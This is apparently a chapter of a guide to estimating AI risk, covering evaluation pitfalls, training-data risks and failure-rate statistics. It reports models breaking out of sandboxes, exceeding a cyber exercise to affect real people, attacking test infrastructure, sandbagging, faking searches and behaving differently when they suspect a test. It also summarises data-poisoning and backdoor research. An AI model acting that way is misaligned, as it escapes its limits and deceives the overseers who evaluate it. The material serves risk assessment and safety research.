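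Smaller trials are quicker, but many are too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials, one with eight participants and the other with ten. It also lists a trial in which the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, so a figure for one model may not apply even to another from the same company.

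A trial's comparison group matters as much as its size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam, Reflection's model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and ten used a competing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI. It could only compare Beam with Kimi K3, and with 20 participants and no statistically significant result, it could not establish whether Beam helps more.

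### How often a system misbehaves unprompted

When a harm scenario begins with the system's own action, the probability of harm depends partly on the system's propensity, or how likely it is to take that action. Anthropic measures one such propensity by placing a model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, and counting how often it uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

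These rates are per opportunity, and ordinary work may offer far fewer opportunities than the test. If one task in 10,000 gave the model a similar opportunity, Mythos 5.2 would misbehave in about three tasks per million and Mythos 5 in about 39. The sandbox test doesn't measure how often such opportunities arise in ordinary work, so that figure has to come from records of how people use the system.

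Propensity also depends on the situation. In another test, AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards, deliberately left internet access on, and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. An analyst should use the rate from the test that most resembles the scenario, because neither 21% nor 39% is a general measure of Mythos 5's propensity to break rules.

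Developers can get closer to a rate per task by testing on a large sample of ordinary work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Such a sample is more informative about programming work like OpenAI's own than about paying invoices for a customer.

### How test results can mislead

*Under-elicitation* means getting less out of a system than it can do, so estimates of its capability are too low. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on the Zero Energy results. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the models diagnose failed experiments. In the computer-based biology study, novices with AI did worse than the models did alone.

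An evaluator can check whether a test understates a system's capability by giving the system more time, money and tools. If the score keeps rising, it is only a lower bound on what the system can do. But when a scenario concerns untrained people, the estimate should include their difficulty in using the model. It should exclude that difficulty only when the attackers are skilled or have had time to learn.

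A model might also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, reports that models can sometimes do this when prompted, but that AISI had not found them doing it spontaneously. One warning sign is failing easy questions while answering harder ones correctly.

*Saturation* occurs when scores reach the top of the scale. The test then cannot register further improvement, so an analyst who relies on changes in the score will underestimate the growth in capability. However, treating a perfect score as complete mastery overestimates capability. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

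Saturation is easy to detect because the best models' scores cluster near the maximum. One remedy is to use harder tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so the test can still distinguish better models. Time and cost can also separate systems with equal scores, as they did for the two Astra models on Zero Energy. Scores at the bottom of the scale create a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy gave no warning that its successors would succeed every time, but giving credit for partial progress might have provided one.

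*Contamination* means that a model was trained on the test material. In a capability test, it makes the score too high, because the model may have memorised answers that it could not have worked out. In a propensity test, it can make the rate of misbehaviour too low, because the model may have learned the approved response to those particular scenarios. Evaluators usually check for contamination by writing new questions and seeing whether the score drops. The score may also drop because the new questions are harder, and the ExploitBench gap could have either cause. Evaluators can distinguish these causes by testing a model whose training ended before either set of questions became public. If that model shows the same gap, the new questions are harder.

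Tests of *narrow tasks* omit some of the steps that lead to harm. They make the estimate too high if the analyst treats success at one step as success at all of them, and too low if the system would help most with an untested step. Even the Active Site trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one process. An analyst can find such gaps by marking every step in the scenario that has no test. Running a narrow test and a broader one on the same model gives some idea of how much the omission matters.

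Models can also cheat, which makes capability scores too high unless someone reads the records of what they did. When AISI accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. A run like this should count as a failure in the capability test and as evidence of misbehaviour in a propensity estimate. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

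### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so the measured propensity would be too low. Evaluators call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

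A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has a stricter measure, which counts only cases where readings of the model's internal activity link awareness of a test to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the measured rate of a behaviour for the effect of awareness.

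A made-up example shows how large the correction could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 31 of 1,000 test scenarios (3.1%) and suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. If one of the 31 cases occurred in the 40 scenarios where it suspected nothing, the rate there is 2.5%, and awareness seems to make little difference. If ten did, the rate there is 25%, about eight times the overall rate. Evaluators should therefore report the two groups separately. The scenarios that arouse no suspicion may also differ in other ways, so a better check is to run the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal the test.

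The bias can also run in the other direction, if a model breaks rules because it believes no real person will be harmed. Mythos 5 reasoned this way during the AISI incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The paper recommends treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it suspects nothing.

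## Training data quality as a risk factor

Tests show how a finished system behaves on the tasks that testers chose. Its training data can help explain that behaviour and point to failures that the tests missed. Developers usually train large language models in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it responds.

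Problems in the data can raise the probability of harm in four ways, and each changes a different term in the estimate.

| Data problem | Term that changes | What an assessor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and errors | Failure rate on the affected inputs | How often and how accurately the data cover a subject, language or group |
| Dangerous knowledge | Whether the capability exists | What the developer removed, and tests of the result |
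| Tampering | Chance of a hidden harmful behaviour | Where the data came from and who could alter them |
| Narrow fine-tuning data | Propensity to misbehave | The examples, their origin, and behaviour before and after training |

### Gaps and errors

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from a collection of educational web text and trained models on the rest. The largest had 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its answers to common health questions were about ten times less correct than those of a model trained on all the text, and it scored near chance on medical exam questions. The two models did about equally well in other subjects.

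An average score can therefore hide a high failure rate on some kinds of input. Suppose the invoice agent misreads one invoice in 10,000 overall, but one in 200 of those written in a language that was rare in its training data. If 1% of invoices are in that language, those invoices account for half of all the errors. A customer that works only in that language faces about 50 times the average failure rate. The estimate needs a separate failure rate for each such group, weighted by its share of use.

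An auditor can look for gaps in training data by counting how often terms appear. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. These counts are a good reason to test a hospital assistant on uncommon drugs first, but they don't give the error rate for those drugs, because nobody knows how many mentions of a drug are enough for a model to answer accurately about it.

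Errors in the data can be even harder to find than gaps. Alber and colleagues also put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. An assessor needs the underlying rates before using that figure. If 10% of responses were harmful to begin with, a relative rise of 4.8% would bring the rate to about 10.5%, but a rise of 4.8 percentage points would bring it to 14.8%.

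Checking the model's answers may be easier than finding one bad training passage in 100,000. Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares answers with a database of medical facts, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. If 1% of all answers are harmful, such a screen would leave harmful answers undetected about 0.08% of the time, assuming errors in real use resemble those in the test.

### Dangerous knowledge

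Training data can also give a model dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the data can prevent this. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. They then asked the models about biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when the questions did not list possible answers. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

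Anyone who downloads a model can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning it. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of such training, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They think the attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training data. The stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

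Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the gap grew with model size. But even their largest model was tiny by current standards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also cites a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model. The paper lists as an open question whether models can acquire dangerous capabilities from harmless data. An assessor should therefore base the estimate on what the model can do after filtering, and give little weight to the fact that it was filtered.

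The assessor should also test the model with relevant documents in the prompt, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Suppose filtering cuts the chance that a model has learned some dangerous knowledge from 50% to 5%, but an attacker can find and supply the missing text in 60% of cases. The chance that the model can use the knowledge then falls only from 80% to 62%. Supplying the text adds less to uplift than to the model's capability, since someone who can find the text could also read it without the model.

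Filtering seems to be much less effective for propensities. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

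### Tampering

*Data poisoning* means putting text into training data to change how a model behaves. It can create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training set grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their data. Researchers had previously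 assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Gibberish is a fairly mild outcome, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt containing the trigger, and counted the prompts on which it issued the attacker's command at least once.

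| Model size (parameters) | Prompts with at least one harmful command in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of trigger. With the weaker kind, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues also cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, it was 1.4%, based on a single training run. Even 2,500 is ten times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor took, so 250 is not a threshold for every harmful behaviour. If the trigger would appear only once in a scenario, an assessor should use the rate for a single attempt, which Hu and colleagues also report.

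Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after a round of clean training on pairs of better and worse answers. A similar round made almost no difference to Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor. The probability that a backdoor survives therefore depends heavily on the backdoor and on the training that follows.

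The probability of harm by this route is the chance that the model contains a working backdoor, times the chance that someone triggers it during the period, times the chance that harm follows. If these are 1%, 20% and 50% for the invoice agent over a year, the probability is 0.1%. Passing ordinary tests barely lowers the 1%, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones and almost never misbehaved without the trigger. A backdoor would also affect all 100 customers at once.

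The 1% is mostly judgement. Experiments show what happens once poisoned text is in the training data, and Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Neither shows how often anyone tries. An auditor can check where the data came from and who could have changed it, but is unlikely to find a few hundred poisoned documents that read like ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring human confirmation of risky ones. For tools that read outside documents, hostile text encountered during use is often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

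### Narrow fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, then asked it a few chosen questions unrelated to programming. The model gave misaligned answers, such as illegal advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

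Training on the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching, so the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. A scanner that counts security flaws would give the two datasets the same score.

Training examples can make a model misaligned even when they contain nothing suspicious. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, removed numbers with bad associations such as 666, and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect (about 8%, against less than 1%), even after the researchers had removed wrong answers and any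 sign of misalignment. The trait passed to the second model only when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model. An auditor can therefore learn more from a record of which model generated the data than from reading the data.

Later work suggests that emergent misalignment is less regular than the first results implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and more strongly in larger ones. The models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment and kept more than 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their own training runs, on one type of model, that stopping early would not be a simple solution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 harmless examples were enough to reduce the misalignment sharply, and later results depended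 on superficial features of the data such as length. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict its alignment scores afterward, which suggests that a dataset's effect depends on the model trained on it.

Harmless data can also change a model's behaviour. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on unusual but benign examples produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, similar to some published rates for fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data. To attribute a change in behaviour to a dataset, an assessor needs to compare its effect with that of equally unusual harmless data.

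The propensity is the term that changes, but none of these percentages can be used in an estimate as they are. They are shares of answers to a few selected questions, and they depend on the format of the answers. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked for answers as code, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. A company that fine-tunes an invoice agent should therefore test it on invoices as well as in conversation.

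### Can a data score replace a behaviour test?

If a data quality score worked, a developer could compute it before training and avoid creating a harmful model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well forecasters can predict a model's behaviour from its training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Forecasters estimated the probability that a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure in a given model.

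Leading AI models that read a sample of the data did little better than guessing. One measure of skill is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, the AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.80. The average squared error of their method's probabilities was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always answering 22%, which is about how often the failures increased.

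So the data do contain information about later behaviour, but the successful method also used other evidence. It combined an AI's reading of the dataset with the model's behaviour before fine-tuning and how often each failure had appeared in earlier training runs, and it used the behaviour of other models to learn how to weigh the three. The method is unproven outside small fine-tuning datasets and multiple-choice tests.

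A data audit is best treated as evidence that changes a probability. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, Chen and colleagues' method was right about 70% of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate for harmful and harmless datasets, and that 22% of datasets are harmful. A warning then raises the probability of a measurable shift in the model's behavior from 22% to 40%, and a clean result lowers it to 11%. To estimate the probability of harm, the assessor must also estimate the size of the shift, how often real use gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, and what happens when it does. There is no accepted formula for these steps.

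Audits can be more useful after a failure. If the invoice agent often misreads Estonian invoices and an audit finds very little Estonian in the agent's training data, the developer has a probable cause and a reason to test other languages that are rare in the data.

### Assessing a system without its data

Outside assessors rarely see the training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An assessor can ask the developer for those details and for the names of any models whose output it used for training.

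The missing data matter less than they seem to for gaps and dangerous knowledge, because an assessor can test the system for both. The assessor can test rare languages or drugs separately, and can measure what the system can do with and without helpful documents. A model that demonstrates a dangerous capability has it regardless of what the developer filtered out.

The best substitute is to run the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also tests a model fine-tuned on matched harmless data, for comparison. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. An assessor who has only the final model can still measure its propensities, but can't tell which data caused them.

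Tampering is the hardest to assess from outside, because a backdoored model can pass every ordinary test. The assessor should still include the probability of tampering in the estimate and show how much the result depends on it. In the example above, if the chance of a working backdoor could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the yearly probability of harm from tampering ranges from 0.01% to 0.5%. If 0.5% exceeds the company's limit, the developer can provide records of where the training data came from or reduce what the agent can do without approval.

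## Robustness: measuring how often the system fails

Most of the failure rates in the examples above are invented. To replace them with measured ones, a developer must run the system many times and count how often it fails. The result describes the system's *robustness*, or how well it keeps working as intended when inputs are unusual or hostile. The failures that matter most are usually rare, so a test often ends without any, and the developer has to work out what that shows about the true failure rate.

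### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer runs the invoice agent on 3,000 invoices and it makes no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. An agent that fails once in 10,000 invoices would pass this test about 74% of the time.

As in the yearly calculation, the probability of n clean, independent runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the chance of failure in one run. As p rises, a clean result becomes less and less plausible. Statisticians usually draw the line where it would happen only 5% of the time:

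(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 3,000 such runs the bound is 0.1%, so the system could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

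The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass the test only 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the test finds one failure in n runs, and to 6.3/n if it finds two. A developer who sees one failure in 3,000 runs can claim a failure rate below about 0.16%. Fixing the fault and rerunning the same invoices does not bring the bound back to 0.1%, because the developer has fitted the agent to the test.

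The developer with 100 customers needed a failure rate below one in 20 million invoices to keep the yearly risk under 1%. By the rule of three, the system would have to process 60 million invoices without a failure to demonstrate that rate, which is as many as those customers handle in 300 years.

### What breaks the rule

The rule assumes independent runs. Suppose the 3,000 runs were 100 invoices processed 30 times each. If the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the invoice, the repeats add almost no information, and the bound is 3/100, or 3%. If the mistakes vary mostly at random between runs, the bound is close to 0.1%. We can't tell which is true from a test with no failures, so the cautious bound is 3%.

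The test inputs must also resemble those in real use. In a random sample of 3,000 invoices, about 30 will be in a language that makes up 1% of the total. If the agent fails on none of the 3,000, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1%, but the bound for that language is 10%. If the developer left out handwritten invoices, the test gives no bound for them. A rate measured on ordinary invoices also doesn't apply to fraudsters, who look for inputs on which the agent fails.

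When a developer changes the model, the count of clean runs restarts from zero unless the developer has other evidence that the change made no difference. The estimate also depends on somebody noticing the failures. If reviewers catch only half of the agent's mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

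Developers can make a test more representative by reusing real inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations that users had held with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was their forecast of the rate after release, which they later measured with the same grader. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

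The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the method beat the assumption of no change on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better than that assumption's.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

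The method also makes models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

An outside assessor can try this with public data. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and by 1.75 when they used recent private data. But neither set of forecasts is good evidence about an invoice agent. The private conversations came from ChatGPT users and excluded business accounts and anything with a file attached.

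The study's method for handling zero failures is useful elsewhere. An analyst who sees no failures still needs a failure rate for the estimate, and zero is too optimistic. When Williams and colleagues compared rates, they added half a failure to the count and one to the number of runs. For 3,000 runs without a failure, this gives 0.017%, about a sixth of the rule-of-three bound.

Tests that reuse real conversations can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour, which is also the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations with no failures. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is less than 10%. In a service with 100 million daily conversations, that failure would happen about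 ten times a day.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Testers can therefore learn from queries that have not yet caused a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a deployment larger than the test will include queries with higher probabilities than any tested.

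Jones and colleagues found that the worst queries get worse in a fairly regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Then, for large n:

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

The analyst estimates the constants c and k from the test and uses them to calculate Q for a larger n. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10^−6), and one query in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 would then have about a one-in-60 chance of producing the behaviour, although no query in the test had a probability close to that. This example uses two points, whereas Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest elicitation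 probabilities in the test.

Jones and colleagues also found that the probability of at least one failure across all the queries can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one.

The method was tested mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries.

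An error of a factor of ten is large enough to change a decision. If the forecast is 0.5% and the developer's limit is 1%, the true value could easily be 5%. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of harmful answers in general. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers had smaller errors.

The main gap in the evidence is that Jones and colleagues never forecast for a set of queries more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real use differs because people find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when it fails.

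The method also needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a probability as low as one in 10,000 takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

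Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as one thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05 failures in 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers. In tests on small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

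Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, and its most likely answer complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

Small changes in wording also made a large difference. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a harmless-looking rewrite raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An analyst therefore needs estimates for many phrasings. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of their rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the 70% also had versions in the 30%. Predicting the worst case for new requests would be harder.

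The technique needs access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), which outside assessors of commercial models rarely have. *RARETRAP*, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), estimates the probability of severe behaviour over a stated distribution of prompts. On ten open models, its estimates agreed closely with those from direct sampling wherever the researchers tried both. The researchers make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer behaviour.

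Researchers check all these methods against brute-force sampling, so nobody has verified them at rates too low for brute force, which is where analysts need them most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rare-event estimates with a method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

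Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder tasks, measuring a failure rate precisely and showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
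| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

RAND's "Driving to Safety" (2016) concluded that test driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before their release. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation. But that calculation assumed no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

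Waymo's driving record is long enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers. The table gives the number of Waymo crashes and the number expected from human drivers over the same distance, both calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as exact.

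| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

A record of zero crashes is weak evidence of safety when the mileage is low. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so it lists a 100% reduction for both cities. In Los Angeles, over 67 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.04 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, over only 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so Waymo's cars could still have a higher rate of these crashes there than human drivers.

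Much of the work is making the human benchmark comparable. Waymo uses police records from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. Across the US, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure as the benchmark would make a driverless fleet look much worse than it is.

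Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, according to Hawkins in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. The comparison excludes freeways, includes little or no snow, and does not adjust for the time of day. It also pools every version of the software, so a new version could be more dangerous without changing the total much.

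The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it may be too easy to beat. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses this. Waymo reports 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021. No similar comparison exists for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The overall finding of fewer injuries is strong because the reductions are large and researchers can reproduce them from public crash reports. It applies to the cities and conditions in the data, and it does not establish how often the cars kill people.

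### Counting AI incidents without knowing the exposure

General-purpose AI has no failure statistics comparable to those for driverless cars. A mile is a reasonable unit of exposure for a car, but chatbot conversations vary widely in risk, since one may be about a poem and the next about a drug dose. US regulators require operators of driverless cars to report even minor crashes, whereas chatbot developers can't see much of the harm their systems' advice causes. Most of the tasks chatbots do also lack an equivalent of the police records used to calculate how often human drivers crash.

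The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies them by type and severity. These lists are useful for finding failure scenarios, and a well-documented case proves that a failure can happen. But they do not give the probability of failure, because they count failures without recording how many times people used the systems safely.

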